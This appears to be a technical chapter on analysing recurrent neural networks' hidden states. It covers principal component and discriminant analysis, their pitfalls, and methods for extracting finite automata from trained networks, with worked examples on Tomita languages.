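Elman found the useful components by inspecting paths along many of them. Seventy components form 2,415 pairs, so the paths of a few sentences may form a neat pattern in one pair by chance. He reported that the embedding pattern appeared in all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes chance less likely, but he did not measure how reliably the pattern distinguished depths of embedding. An analyst can guard against chance patterns by choosing the components on one set of sentences and testing them on another.

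Discarding components also distorts distances. The squared distance between two hidden states is the sum of their squared differences on all N components, so leaving some out can only bring points closer together. Points that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the state space, but points that coincide in the plot may be far apart there too.

This distortion can be severe when the variance is spread over many components. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, examined a feedforward network with 300 hidden units that had learned to pronounce 2,998 English words without error. The first three components accounted for only 24% of the variance, and for only 38% even in a version with 30 hidden units. On a plot of the first two components, exceptions such as "give" appeared among regular words with a different vowel sound. Bullinaria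 obtained somewhat better plots with multidimensional scaling, which moves points around a plane until the rank order of their distances matches the original as closely as possible. For the average states of 65 letter-to-sound pairs, the rank correlation with the original distances rose from 0.56 to 0.82, although the exceptions still caused problems.

A component can also account for most of the variance and have no effect on a particular output. In the two-unit example, if the output unit for "hears" has weights of −10 and 10, its total input is 2 after "boy" and −2 after "boys", which gives activations of 0.88 and 0.12. Moving the hidden state along component 1, which has 95% of the variance, changes both units equally and so has no effect on this output. The choice between singular and plural depends entirely on component 2, which has the other 5%.

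### Orderly curves from random paths

A random path can look highly organised when plotted on its principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. For a long walk, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The position on component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give looping Lissajous curves.

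Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied the weights of networks during training, not hidden states, and found that the training path of an image classifier with about 25 million weights looked almost the same as a random walk. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) extends the warning to signals that vary smoothly in time or space, whose principal components oscillate even if the signals do not. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in a commentary on Shinn's results, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, that very different datasets can have the same components. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the purposeful drunkard*, applies the random-walk argument to transformers, the architecture of most current language models. Each layer adds an update to a running total, so the activations can trace such a curve from layer to layer without any pattern in the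 processing.

These results do not directly undermine Elman's plots, because he computed his components from thousands of sentences rather than from the single path he was plotting, and he compared paths that differed in a known property. Contraction also weakens the effect. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulations, the curves were unrecognisable over 1,000 steps when each step also removed a tenth of the walk's distance from the centre. A recurrent network that forgets its past within a few symbols should therefore not produce them on a long string. The curves are more likely when the hidden state changes slowly or when the components are computed from a single long path.

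Simulated random paths with steps of the same size and the same tendency to return to the centre are a better control than shuffling the states in time. Shuffling is inadequate because it leaves the covariance matrix, and therefore the components, unchanged.

### Finding directions that affect the output

Dennis Sanger proposed contribution analysis in 1989 to take the output weights into account. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, define it, the contribution of hidden unit i to output unit j is

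cᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ hᵢ sⱼ

where wⱼᵢ is the output weight, hᵢ is the hidden unit's activation, and sⱼ is +1 if the correct output is high and −1 if it is low. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. A very active unit with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The analyst then applies principal component analysis to the contributions instead of the activations.

Shultz and Elman applied the method to feedforward networks that compared the sum of two numbers with a third. In all three networks they trained, one component separated "greater" from "less" and a second separated "equal" from "unequal". The factor sⱼ caused a problem when a network had to tell apart two interlocking spirals. Each point (x, y) on one spiral has a counterpart (−x, −y) on the other. For connections that run directly from input to output, reversing the signs of both the input and the target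 leaves the contribution unchanged, so the analysis gave points from opposite classes the same values. Shultz and Oshima-Takane therefore left the factor out in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks* (1994).

Contributions to the current output also do not show what a recurrent network stores for later. After "boy who boys", the grammatical number of the first noun need not contribute to any output at that step, but the network must retain it for the main verb.

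Researchers later tested directions by changing the hidden state along them and observing the output. In the two-unit example, moving the state after "boy" by 0.28 along component 2 turns it into the state after "boys", and the activation of the "hears" unit drops from 0.88 to 0.12. Researchers can also change the state and then let the network read the following words. If Elman's network used component 2 to remember number, changing the state along it during the relative clause should change the predicted form of the main verb, but Elman did not run this test.

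Another later method works from the network's equations instead of a plot. David Sussillo and Omri Barak searched for fixed points, which are hidden states that the network maps to themselves under a constant input, and for points where the state moves very slowly. Near a fixed point h*, the update is approximately

h(t+1) − h* ≈ J (h(t) − h*)

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the update at h*. Differences along an eigenvector of J shrink if its eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value and grow if it is larger. An eigenvalue close to 1 therefore marks a direction in which the network can hold information for many steps, however little variance that direction has.

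### Finding directions that separate known groups

Discriminant analysis starts from labels that the analyst supplies, such as the automaton state each string reaches. It splits the covariance matrix as S = W + B, where W is the variation within groups and B is the variation between the group means. The leading eigenvectors of S⁻¹B are the directions that best separate the groups relative to the total variation. G groups give at most G − 1 such directions.

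The method can find separations that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Bullinaria used it on the 300-unit network to separate words with the long "i" of "pint" from words with the short "i" of "tint". With 160 examples it separated them perfectly, but it did the same when he assigned the examples to the two groups at random. When there are fewer examples than hidden units, some direction will nearly always separate the two groups. With all 511 examples, the ratio of between-group to total variation was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction still misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly.

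Wiles and Bloesch, in *Operators and curried functions*, applied discriminant analysis under safer conditions, to a simple recurrent network with only five hidden units and three training sets of 700 patterns each. Each input sequence began with a logical function (AND, OR or XOR), followed by 0s and 1s. At each step the network had to apply the function to the current digit and its own previous output. The minimal machine for this task has six states, one for each combination of function and last output, and the hidden states fell into six matching regions. The labels specified these six groups in advance, but the results were similar when the groups came from cluster analysis. Extra output targets during training helped the network form these groups by indicating which information to keep.

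Wiles and Bloesch then drew a separate plot for each input symbol, with a line from every hidden state to its successor. The symbol for AND took all states to a single region. A 1 moved states in each XOR region to the other but left states in the two AND regions where they were. One can read the six-state machine from these plots by eye.

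## Extracting an automaton by dividing the state space into cells

Wiles and Bloesch could identify an automaton from their plots because their network was very small. *Second-order recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference* (Giles, Chen and colleagues, 1991) described an algorithm that needs neither plots nor labels. It divides the state space into equal cells, treats each cell that the network enters as a state of an automaton, and follows every symbol from each of these cells to the next. The resulting automaton is always deterministic. But the algorithm tests only one hidden state in each cell, so the automaton can disagree with the network without the disagreement showing up during the search.

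Jacobsson found in 2006 that this was still the most widely used extraction method. Almost every paper that proposed a new method cited the fuller account in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992). Omlin and Giles restated the algorithm in 1996, and the description below follows the same scheme.

### The algorithm

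The analyst chooses a quantization level q and cuts the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, numbered from 0 to q − 1. A unit with activation hᵢ falls in interval

cᵢ = ⌊q hᵢ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and an activation of exactly 1 goes in the last interval. The list (c₁, …, c_N) identifies the cell. With q = 3, for example, the hidden state (0.98, 0.05) lies in cell (2, 0). For each cell it has met, the program stores one automaton state and one hidden state, which is called the representative here.

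1. Set the network to the hidden state that began every training string. Create the start state of the automaton for its cell, store the hidden state as the representative, and put the new automaton state in a queue.
2. Take the first automaton state from the queue. Load its representative into the network, feed in one symbol, and find the cell of the resulting hidden state.
3. If that cell has no automaton state yet, create one, store the hidden state as its representative, and add it to the end of the queue.
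4. Record a transition on that symbol to the automaton state of the cell, whether it is new or old.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the same representative for every other symbol, then go on to the next state in the queue. Stop when the queue is empty.
6. Mark each automaton state as accepting if the response unit is above 0.5 in its representative.
7. Minimise the automaton.

Giles and colleagues point out that the method applies to any recurrent network that works in discrete steps, whatever its order or number of layers. In a simple recurrent network, the program reads the separate output unit in step 6. The networks Giles and colleagues used read an end marker after each string, so the program has to feed the marker to each representative before it reads the response unit. Training never corrected that unit before the marker.

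In step 2, the analyst must be able to set the network's hidden state directly. If that is impossible, the program can store the string that first reached each cell and replay it from the start.

*State-space partition methods*, a section of Forcada's account of automaton extraction, describes the network as processing all possible input strings, with pruning to reduce this infinite set to a finite one. The strings form a tree in which each string branches into its extensions by one symbol, and the program searches it breadth-first. When a string reaches a cell that already has an automaton state, the program records the transition and abandons that branch. If the string is still in the cell it was in one symbol earlier, the transition is a loop. The search must end because there are at most q^N cells and the program expands each of them once.

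After the program prunes a branch, the network never processes the longer strings on it. The first hidden state to reach a cell represents every other hidden state in that cell, so the automaton's answer for those strings depends on the representative of the cell where the program stopped.

### A worked example

In Omlin and Giles's example for the language of strings without 000, there are two units and q = 3, and the search visits six of the nine cells. The small network below has the same dimensions and the same outcome, with weights set by hand so that each step can be checked on a calculator. Its first unit, h₁, is the response unit, and g is the sigmoid:

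| Symbol | New h₁ | New h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | g(24h₁ + 16h₂ − 28) | g(6h₂ − 6) |
| 1 | g(24h₁ + 16h₂ − 20) | g(6h₂ + 4) |

The second unit, h₂, tracks the number of consecutive 0s. It is close to 1 after a 1, about 0.5 after one 0, and close to 0 after two. The response unit stays high until the network reads a 0 while h₂ is close to 0, which means that the string now contains 000.

The search begins at (1, 1). A 0 takes the network to (1.00, 0.50), which is in a new cell, so the program creates state B. A 1 leaves the network in the starting cell, which gives a loop. From B, a 0 leads to another new cell, and a 1 leads back to the first. The complete search takes 12 network updates, one for each of two symbols from each of six states. In the table, "low", "middle" and "high" are the three intervals of a unit's range:

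| State | First string to reach the cell | Representative (h₁, h₂) | Cell | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | empty | (1.00, 1.00) | high, high | B | A | yes |
| B | 0 | (1.00, 0.50) | high, middle | C | A | yes |
| C | 00 | (0.98, 0.05) | high, low | D | A | yes |
| D | 000 | (0.02, 0.00) | low, low | D | E | no |
| E | 0001 | (0.00, 0.98) | low, high | F | E | no |
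| F | 00010 | (0.00, 0.47) | low, middle | D | E | no |

The network never enters the three cells in which h₁ is in its middle interval, so the automaton has no states for them.

D, E and F exist because the second unit keeps counting 0s after the string has already failed, when the count no longer affects the answer. Minimisation merges them into one state, q4, because all three reject and lead only to one another. A, B and C stay separate and correspond to q1, q2 and q3, which gives the four-state machine for this language.

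### What the representative conceals

The extracted automaton is deterministic because each cell is represented by a single hidden state. A given symbol takes that hidden state to exactly one new hidden state, which lies in exactly one cell, so the transition table has one entry for every cell and symbol. Jacobsson contrasts this with recording hidden states while the network reads a sample of strings. With that method, two recorded states in the same cell may go to different cells on the same symbol, which creates conflicts in the table, and some symbols may never occur in some cells, which leaves gaps.

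The search does not check for these conflicts. Suppose the analyst runs the example again with q = 2, so that each unit is either below 0.5 or not. From the start, a 0 takes the network to (1.00, 0.50). Giles and colleagues count 0.5 as part of the upper half, so the network is still in its starting cell. A 1 from the start also leaves it in that cell. The search therefore stops after two updates with a single accepting state, and the extracted machine accepts every string, although the network rejects 000.

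Other hidden states in that cell would have led to a different cell. After 001 the network is at (0.99, 0.99), in the same cell as the start, but another 0 lowers h₂ to 0.48, which puts the network in a different cell. The program never feeds 001 to the network because it has already stopped exploring strings that begin with 0. A sample of strings that included 0010 would have revealed the conflict.

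The six-state machine at q = 3 conceals a different fault. From state E, the program feeds in a 1, finds that the hidden state has moved only from (0.00, 0.98) to (0.01, 1.00), and records a loop. If the network goes on reading 1s, however, the response unit slowly rises:

| Number of 1s after 000 | h₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.24 |
| 13 | 0.85 |

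The network therefore rejects 000 followed by twelve 1s but accepts 000 followed by thirteen. The extracted machine describes the language perfectly and rejects both strings, so it differs from the network on the second. Jacobsson credits pruning with keeping this kind of drift out of extracted machines, which helps someone who wants to learn the language but hides part of what the network does. Even q = 100 would not reveal the drift, because h₁ is 0.032 after four 1s and 0.038 after five. Both values fall in the same interval, so the program would record a loop there.

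A cell's representative also determines whether the whole cell accepts. In Jacobsson's illustration, which again has two units and q = 3, one cell contains both accepting and rejecting hidden states, and the automaton labels the cell according to whichever state was reached first. If the network's response unit is one of the hidden units, this can happen when q is odd, because the threshold of 0.5 then lies inside the middle interval. An even q avoids this by placing a boundary at the threshold.

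The order of the symbols can also matter. If a 0 from one state and a 1 from another lead into the same new cell, the program uses the hidden state it computes first to represent that cell, and everything beyond the cell depends on that hidden state. A different branching order can therefore produce a different automaton, as Giles and colleagues note. Vahed and Omlin warn more generally that limiting how much of the state space is explored may lower fidelity, perhaps even on the training strings.

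The remedy is to compare the finished machine with the network on strings that the search did not follow. In the example, a test on all strings up to length 15 would miss the drift, because it first appears at length 16.

### Extraction during training

The program needs only a fixed set of weights, so an analyst can run it repeatedly during training. Giles and colleagues did this with a four-unit network learning Tomita's fourth language, the one in the worked example. They plotted the number of states in the extracted machine, before and after minimisation, over about 70 passes through the training data for several values of q.

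The extracted machine began small, grew, and then shrank as the network learned the language. Midway through training, a higher q gave a larger machine. At the end, the minimised machine had four states, like the correct automaton, whatever the value of q. The unminimised machines remained larger and still varied with q. None had more than about 35 states, although q = 4 allows 4⁴ = 256 cells.

A network that gives the same answer to every string yields a machine whose states are all equivalent. Minimisation reduces this machine to a single state however many cells the network visits, so the small size at the beginning is not a sign of early learning. The machine then grows, probably because the network already separates many strings but does so inconsistently, so that few states are equivalent.

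The agreement between the minimised machines is more informative. Changing q moves most of the cell boundaries, and machines that depended on where those boundaries fell would be unlikely to keep minimising to the same four states. The 1991 conference paper likewise reported that the automata extracted from a well-trained network form an equivalence class, meaning that they all accept the same language. In these experiments, however, the researchers already knew the language and could recognise the correct automaton when it appeared.

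### Recovering an unknown grammar

To remove this advantage, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random automaton over 0 and 1, whose minimal form had ten states, and did not look at it. They could get only labelled strings from the program. The training set was the first 1,000 strings, ordered by length and then alphabetically, which includes nearly every string of up to nine symbols.

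They trained two second-order networks with six hidden units and two with ten, each from random starting weights between −1 and 1. Training began with a small part of the data. Once a network had learned that part, or had gone through it 1,000 times, the training program added ten strings that the network still misclassified and resumed training. Both runs with ten units and one of the two with six converged, meaning that the network classified all the training strings correctly.

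Giles and colleagues then extracted machines from the converged networks at various values of q. Without the true automaton to compare them with, they needed another way to choose. They looked for a minimised machine that kept reappearing across networks and values of q, and preferred a small one. One ten-state machine met this test:

| Network | Values of q that gave the ten-state machine | Cells available at those values |
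|---|---|---|
| Six units (the run that converged) | 2, 3 and 4 | 64, 729 and 4,096 |
| Ten units (one of the two runs) | 2 | 1,024 |

The other minimised machines all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues chose the ten-state machine, then retrieved the grammar from the program and found that the machine matched it exactly.

The researchers committed to an answer before seeing the true one, so this is stronger evidence than extraction from a network trained on a familiar language. The recovered machine also correctly classified the small share of strings that the networks misclassified. The results across values of q support the guess too, because the incorrect machines differed from each other. But three of the four successful extractions came from the same network, so they are not four independent confirmations. The test covered only one grammar,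 and one of the three converged networks did not yield the correct machine at any reported value of q.

The large machines are not necessarily worse descriptions of the networks. A network that misclassifies a few hundred strings does not compute the ten-state language exactly, and a machine that reproduced its errors might well need many more states. Finer cells may also separate hidden states that differ only slightly, and a single misclassified continuation prevents minimisation from merging them. A machine's size alone does not show which explanation applies.

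### The cost of the search

The number of possible cells, q^N, grows exponentially with the number of hidden units:

| Hidden units | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 7 × 10²³ | about 10³⁰ |

The program stores only the cells it visits, which in small networks are usually a small fraction of the total. One reason is contraction, which gathers the hidden states into clumps and leaves most of the cube empty.

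If the search visits M cells and the alphabet has L symbols, it needs exactly L × M network updates. Each update of a second-order network takes about N² multiplications, so the search takes about L·M·N² in all. The minimisation algorithm that Giles and colleagues used takes time proportional to M². With pruning, each visited cell adds one update per symbol, so for a given M the search time grows in proportion to L. A larger alphabet can still make the search much longer in practice, because the additional symbols may take the network into more cells. Jacobsson writes that the search time grows exponentially with the number of input symbols, but that would be true only without pruning.

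Many of those cells may be irrelevant to the task. Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke trained simple recurrent networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in a sequence, and kept 100 networks per task that made no errors on the predictable symbols. In one task, the sequence consisted of the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order. Only an a can follow a b, but the search feeds the network all six letters after a b and continues from all the resulting hidden states, including ones the network would never enter while reading a real sequence. The search did more of this unnecessary work on the six-letter task than on their two tasks with only two symbols.

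These extra cells also complicate the extracted machine. Minimisation does not merge two states that behave differently only after an impossible string, such as one with d after b. An analyst can avoid this by following only transitions that occur in real sequences, but then the table is no longer guaranteed to be complete and free of conflicts.

A single search always ends, but a program that keeps raising q until the extracted machine agrees with the data may never end. Jacobsson and Ziemke ran such a program on networks trained to predict strings of up to about ten 0s followed by the same number of 1s. It needed a q of at least 21, and for 15% of the networks it never found a machine that agreed with the data.

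For larger networks, the main obstacle is the number of visited cells. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) calls this a "state space explosion" and notes that the original demonstrations used networks with eight hidden values, whereas networks in practical use had hundreds or thousands. The problem can occur even at q = 2, the lowest useful setting. Suppose 20 units have activations close to 0.5 whenever the network is in what an observer would call a single state. Small variations can push each activation to either side of the boundary, so this single cluster of hidden states can occupy up to 2²⁰ cells, or about a million.

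Researchers have since tried q = 2 on gated networks, a later and more widely used kind of recurrent network, with 50 to 500 units in each layer. For networks with 50 units per layer, trained on data from random five-state automata over three letters, the extracted machines had between 17,000 and 21,000 states on average. With 500 units per layer and ten-state automata, the search had found at least 60,000 states when it reached its 500-second time limit, but so many transitions were still unexplored that the partial machines could process almost none of the test strings of length 50. When the machines could process a string, their output nearly always matched the network's. This agreement may be weak evidence of a good extraction, because with so many cells almost every hidden state can have its own, in which case the machine is little more than a list of the hidden states the search visited.

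## Choosing the partition and resolving conflicting transitions

The equal-interval search fixes its cells in advance and tries every symbol from each cell it visits. Other extraction methods fit the cells to the recorded hidden states, record only the transitions that occur while the network reads sample strings, or do both. In the sampled transitions, the same symbol may lead from one cell to two different cells, which can reveal a bad partition. Methods that resolve this conflict differently can extract different automata from the same network.

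### How conflicts and gaps arise

Take the two-unit network for strings without 000 again, with each unit's range cut in half. Here the analyst runs it on two strings, 0010 and 000, and records every hidden state:

| Symbols read | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1.00, 1.00) | high, high |
| 0 | (1.00, 0.50) | high, high |
| 00 | (0.98, 0.05) | high, low |
| 000 | (0.02, 0.00) | low, low |
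| 001 | (0.99, 0.99) | high, high |
| 0010 | (1.00, 0.48) | high, low |

Counting the moves between cells gives this transition table:

| Cell | Next cell on 0 | Next cell on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | high, high (twice); high, low (three times) | no record |
| high, low | low, low (once) | high, high (once) |
| low, low | no record | no record |

The first row contains a conflict, and three entries are gaps. If the analyst keeps only the more frequent transition, a 0 leads from the starting cell to (high, low) and a second 0 leads to the rejecting cell. The resulting automaton rejects 00, which the network accepts. The search on the same partition produced an automaton that accepts every string, including those the network rejects.

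Splitting each range into three removes the conflict, because the states after 0 and 0010 then have a cell of their own. Four of the eight entries are still empty, and filling them requires more strings in the sample.

### Moving the boundaries

Watrous and Kuhn treated a conflict as a sign that the boundaries were in the wrong places. They made a histogram of each hidden unit's recorded activations and put a boundary halfway between neighbouring peaks. They then followed the sample strings from cell to cell, starting again after either of two corrections:

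- If a symbol led from one cell to two different cells, they moved or removed boundaries so that the two destinations became one cell.
- If a cell contained the ends of both accepted and rejected strings, they moved or added boundaries to divide it.

These corrections can work against each other. In the example, merging the two cells with high h₁ removes the first conflict but creates another, because a 0 can now lead from the merged cell either back to that cell or to the rejecting cell. Merging the rejecting cell too would mix accepted and rejected strings. Watrous and Kuhn concluded that if no set of boundaries works, the network may have no finite-state interpretation. Jacobsson finds their account of the splitting step vague and suspects that the step may need a person to intervene.

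A simpler approximation keeps a list of reference vectors and assigns a hidden state to one of them if every unit's activation is within a threshold θ of the vector's corresponding component. Otherwise the hidden state becomes a new reference vector. The thresholds that worked ranged from 0.1 to 0.00001, so a value that suits one network may not work for another.

Watrous and Kuhn trained 35 networks with three state units, five for each Tomita language, on Tomita's examples. Only four classified all strings up to length 10 correctly. A fifth network did so for language 4 after training on about a tenth of those strings. They extracted a correct automaton from each of the five, although it was not always minimal.

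The results for language 1, strings made only of 1s, show that an extracted machine can behave differently from its network. One correct automaton came from the network that began to oscillate on a long run of 1s, so the automaton did not show that failure. Another network accepted runs of up to eight 1s but rejected runs of nine and ten, which were missing from its training examples. Its extracted machine also limited the length of the run, but to seven instead of eight.

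A third network classified only 67% of the strings correctly, yet the machine extracted from it was correct except for one state wrongly marked as accepting. One wrong label can affect hundreds of strings, so the machine may have captured the network's errors well. Watrous and Kuhn did not report how often the machine and the network agreed.

### Clustering the hidden states

Boundaries on individual units always produce rectangular cells. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth used k-means clustering instead, which adapts the cells to the recorded hidden states. The algorithm starts with k random centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This produces k cells, however many hidden units the network has.

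Zeng and colleagues still used a search to find the transitions. They set the network's hidden state to each centre, fed in each symbol, and took the centre nearest to the result as the next state. This avoids conflicts and gaps. But one point still stands for the whole cell, as in the equal-interval search, and because that point is an average, the network may never reach it.

They obtained more reliable results with a large k, such as 20, than with one close to the number of states they expected. Minimisation can merge surplus clusters but cannot divide a cluster that mixes two states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* likewise warns that k may greatly affect the result, especially if k is too small. Jacobsson reports that Frasconi, Gori, Maggini and Soda developed a similar k-means method in 1996, apparently independently. Manolios and Fanelli combined clustering with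 sampling and restarted the clustering from new random centres until the transitions had no conflicts, though this was not guaranteed to happen.

Alquezar and Sanfeliu used conflicts to decide when to stop merging. According to Jacobsson, their method starts with a prefix tree, which has one state for each beginning of a training string. For the strings 0010 and 000, the states are the six rows of the first table above. The method then repeatedly merges the two closest states until another merge would produce an inconsistency.

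In the example, the state for the empty string merges with the state after 001, and the state after 0 merges with the state after 0010. The next candidates are the group containing 0 and the state after 00, but if they merged, reading a 0 would lead from the merged state both to itself and to the rejecting state after 000, so merging stops. The four remaining states correspond to q1 to q4. Alquezar and Sanfeliu's machines could output "unknown" as well as accept or reject, so they did not have to accept or reject a string when the training strings did not determine which was correct.

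Tiňo and Šajda used a self-organising map in *Learning and Extracting Initial Mealy Automata with a Modular Neural Network Model* (1995). The map is a set of units in a fixed layout, here a star. Forcada explains in *Using Kohonen's self-organizing maps* that each unit gets a position in the state space, and units that are neighbours in the layout get nearby positions. Each hidden state then belongs to the cell of its nearest unit. Their networks translated input strings into output strings, so Tiňo and Šajda extracted Mealy machines, which produce an output on each transition. They read the transitions from the training strings and used another algorithm to remove inconsistent ones. Jacobsson notes that this algorithm could fail, leaving no deterministic machine.

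### Majority transitions and a rescue state

Conflicts are harder to avoid when the network has only partly learned its task. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues studied a simple recurrent network trained on a primary-school reader. They replaced the words of 106 short sentences with ten categories, such as noun, verb and end of sentence, and trained the network to predict the next category. With nine hidden units, the network predicted the next category correctly 69% of the time.

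One method clusters the hidden states with k-means and records the transitions as the network reads the text. If the same word category leads from one cluster to several others, the method keeps the most frequent transition. It resolves conflicting outputs the same way. If the automaton meets a category with no recorded transition, it jumps to a "rescue state" and predicts a noun, the most common category. By default, the rescue state is the one the network entered earliest in a sentence on average.

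| Model | Transitions or rules | Correct predictions on the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton, 6 states | 34 | 43% |
| Automaton, 8 states | 39 | 54% |
| Automaton, 12 states | 53 | 57% |
| Automaton, 18 states | 62 | 60% |
| Automaton, 22 states | 68 | 59% |
| Trigram model (uses the last two categories) | 42 | 62% |
| Network | – | 69% |

The automata needed the rescue state for at most 4.2% of the text. The transitions came from this same text, so the figure is little guide to how often the automata would need the rescue state on new sentences. On this text, an automaton lacks a transition only when the majority rule has sent it to a cluster that the network was not in at that point.

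Dropping rare transitions from a ten-state automaton cut their number from 45 to 23 but lowered the share of text predicted correctly only from 53% to 51%, though the automaton used the rescue state six times as often. The smaller automaton's score ranged from 49% to 54% depending on which state was chosen as the rescue state.

Schellhammer and colleagues acknowledged that the trigram model was more compact and slightly more accurate, but they preferred the automaton because it was easier to understand. For example, three of its eight states follow a noun, and they differ in how far into the sentence the noun usually comes. However, a majority rule makes the network look more orderly than it is, because the diagram does not distinguish a transition that always occurred from one that was only slightly more common than the alternatives. Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) avoided this by keeping all the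 transitions and attaching their observed frequencies as probabilities, although their machines did not model the network's output.

### Stopping at the first consistent machine

Every method has a setting that controls the number of cells, such as q, k or θ, and different settings can produce different automata that all fit the training data. For the equal-interval method, Omlin and Giles proposed choosing the first automaton that labels every training string correctly. The analyst starts with q = 2, extracts and minimises an automaton, and checks it against the training strings, raising q by one and repeating the process until an automaton passes.

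The selection rule is based on a preference for simplicity. A coarse partition usually gives a small automaton, and a small automaton that fits all the examples is more likely to have captured the rule behind them than a large one, which can treat many strings as special cases. In the two-unit example, the selection rule rejects the q = 2 machine if any training string contains 000, and stops at q = 3.

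The rule compares the automaton with the training labels, not with the network. It therefore favours accuracy over fidelity, and can select an automaton that corrects the network's mistakes. If the network misclassifies some of its training strings, the rule may also never select an automaton, because finer cells tend to bring the automaton closer to the network, including its errors. Blair and Pollack instead kept refining the partition to see whether the automaton would stop growing.

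### Making the states discrete during training

The choice of cells matters less if the network has only a few distinct hidden states. Zeng and colleagues wanted this because, in 14 of 15 trained networks, the clusters were well separated on short strings but drifted together on long ones until they were indistinguishable. The exception had learned a simple vending machine, for which every long string is legal.

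Rounding the activations only after training reduced one network's accuracy on the training set from 100% to 85%, because the activations had not clustered at the values they were rounded to. Zeng and colleagues therefore rounded during training as well. After each symbol, a hidden unit passed on 0.8 if its activation was at least 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. A step function has no useful slope for gradient descent, so they used the slope of the original sigmoid instead.

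A network of this kind has at most 2^N hidden states and is a finite automaton by construction. For Tomita's fourth language, a trained network used six states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four. The states could not drift, no matter how long the string was. Training took about 30% more passes than it did for ordinary networks.

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, objected both to clustering after training, when the hidden states may not form natural groups, and to the step function, which makes the training error jump at some weights and stay flat between them. Their alternative, DOLCE, introduces the discreteness gradually. It assumes that each hidden state h is a noisy copy of one of several true states c₁, c₂, …, and gives each true state the probability

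p(i | h) ∝ πᵢ σᵢ⁻ᴺ exp(−|h − cᵢ|² / 2σᵢ²)

where πᵢ is how common state i is overall and σᵢ is the amount of noise around it. The network then continues from the average Σᵢ cᵢ p(i | h) instead of from h.

Suppose there is one hidden unit and two equally common true states, at 0.2 and 0.8. If h is 0.6 and σ is 0.5 for both states, the average is 0.54, so the hidden state moves only slightly. If σ is 0.1, the average is 0.80, almost exactly the nearer state. DOLCE reduces the noise level σ as the training error falls, so the hidden states become discrete as the network learns the task. Training also adjusts the positions of the true states, and a penalty on the spread of the πᵢ removes unnecessary states.

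Das and Mozer compared five approaches on all seven Tomita languages, using ten networks per approach for each language and 3,000 test strings. The two versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than ordinary networks, networks clustered after training, and networks with a step function. The experiment measured how well the networks classified strings, but did not test how well automata could be extracted from them.

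These designs help someone who wants a reliable automaton, but they weaken the case that recurrent networks develop automaton states by themselves. Kolen had objected that the clusters in ordinary networks came from the architecture instead of from learning. In a self-clustering network the designer builds in the clusters, so finding them doesn't show that learning produced them, although training still determines which states the network uses and how they connect. Jacobsson adds that an extraction method developed for such networks may not work on others, and most analysts want to examine a network that already exists.

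### Splitting cells only where behaviour differs

Clustering and grids both divide the state space by distance, although distant hidden states may behave identically and close ones differently. Jacobsson's algorithm CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) uses the conflicts themselves to decide where to divide it. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, give a version in which the output depends on the current state, as in the automata here:

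1. Record the hidden states, symbols and outputs while the network reads sample strings, and put all the hidden states in a single cell.
2. Count the transitions between cells and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. If a cell contains hidden states with different outputs, label each hidden state by its output. If its outputs agree but some symbol leads to several cells, take the symbol with the most uncertain destination and label the hidden states by the cell it led to.
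4. Compute the mean hidden state for each label, and split the cell by assigning each point to the nearest mean. Repeat the split if some labels are still mixed.
5. Merge cells that the data give no reason to distinguish, even if they are far apart in the state space.
6. Return to step 2 until every recorded transition is certain.

On the strings 0010 and 000, the first split separates the rejected state after 000 from all the others. Among the accepted states, only the one after 00 moves to the rejecting cell on a 0, so the second split gives it its own cell. The third split separates the state after 0, which moves to that new cell on a 0, from the states after the empty string and 001. The state after 0010 has no recorded successor, so it joins the state after 0, which is closest to it. The three splits produce four cells, corresponding to q1 to q4, without requiring a value for q or k.

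Jacobsson tested the algorithm on 100 networks that predicted strings of up to ten a's followed by the same number of b's. It extracted an 11-state machine from each. Dividing the state space into equal intervals typically required a grid of at least 40 by 40 cells to match the same networks, and produced machines with 25 to 70 states.

CrySSMEx also extracted a 19-state machine from a network with 1,000 hidden units, far too many to partition with a grid. But this case was easy because the network was untrained. Its random weights lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so each input symbol shrank the distances between hidden states to less than a tenth, and the effect of earlier inputs disappeared almost immediately.

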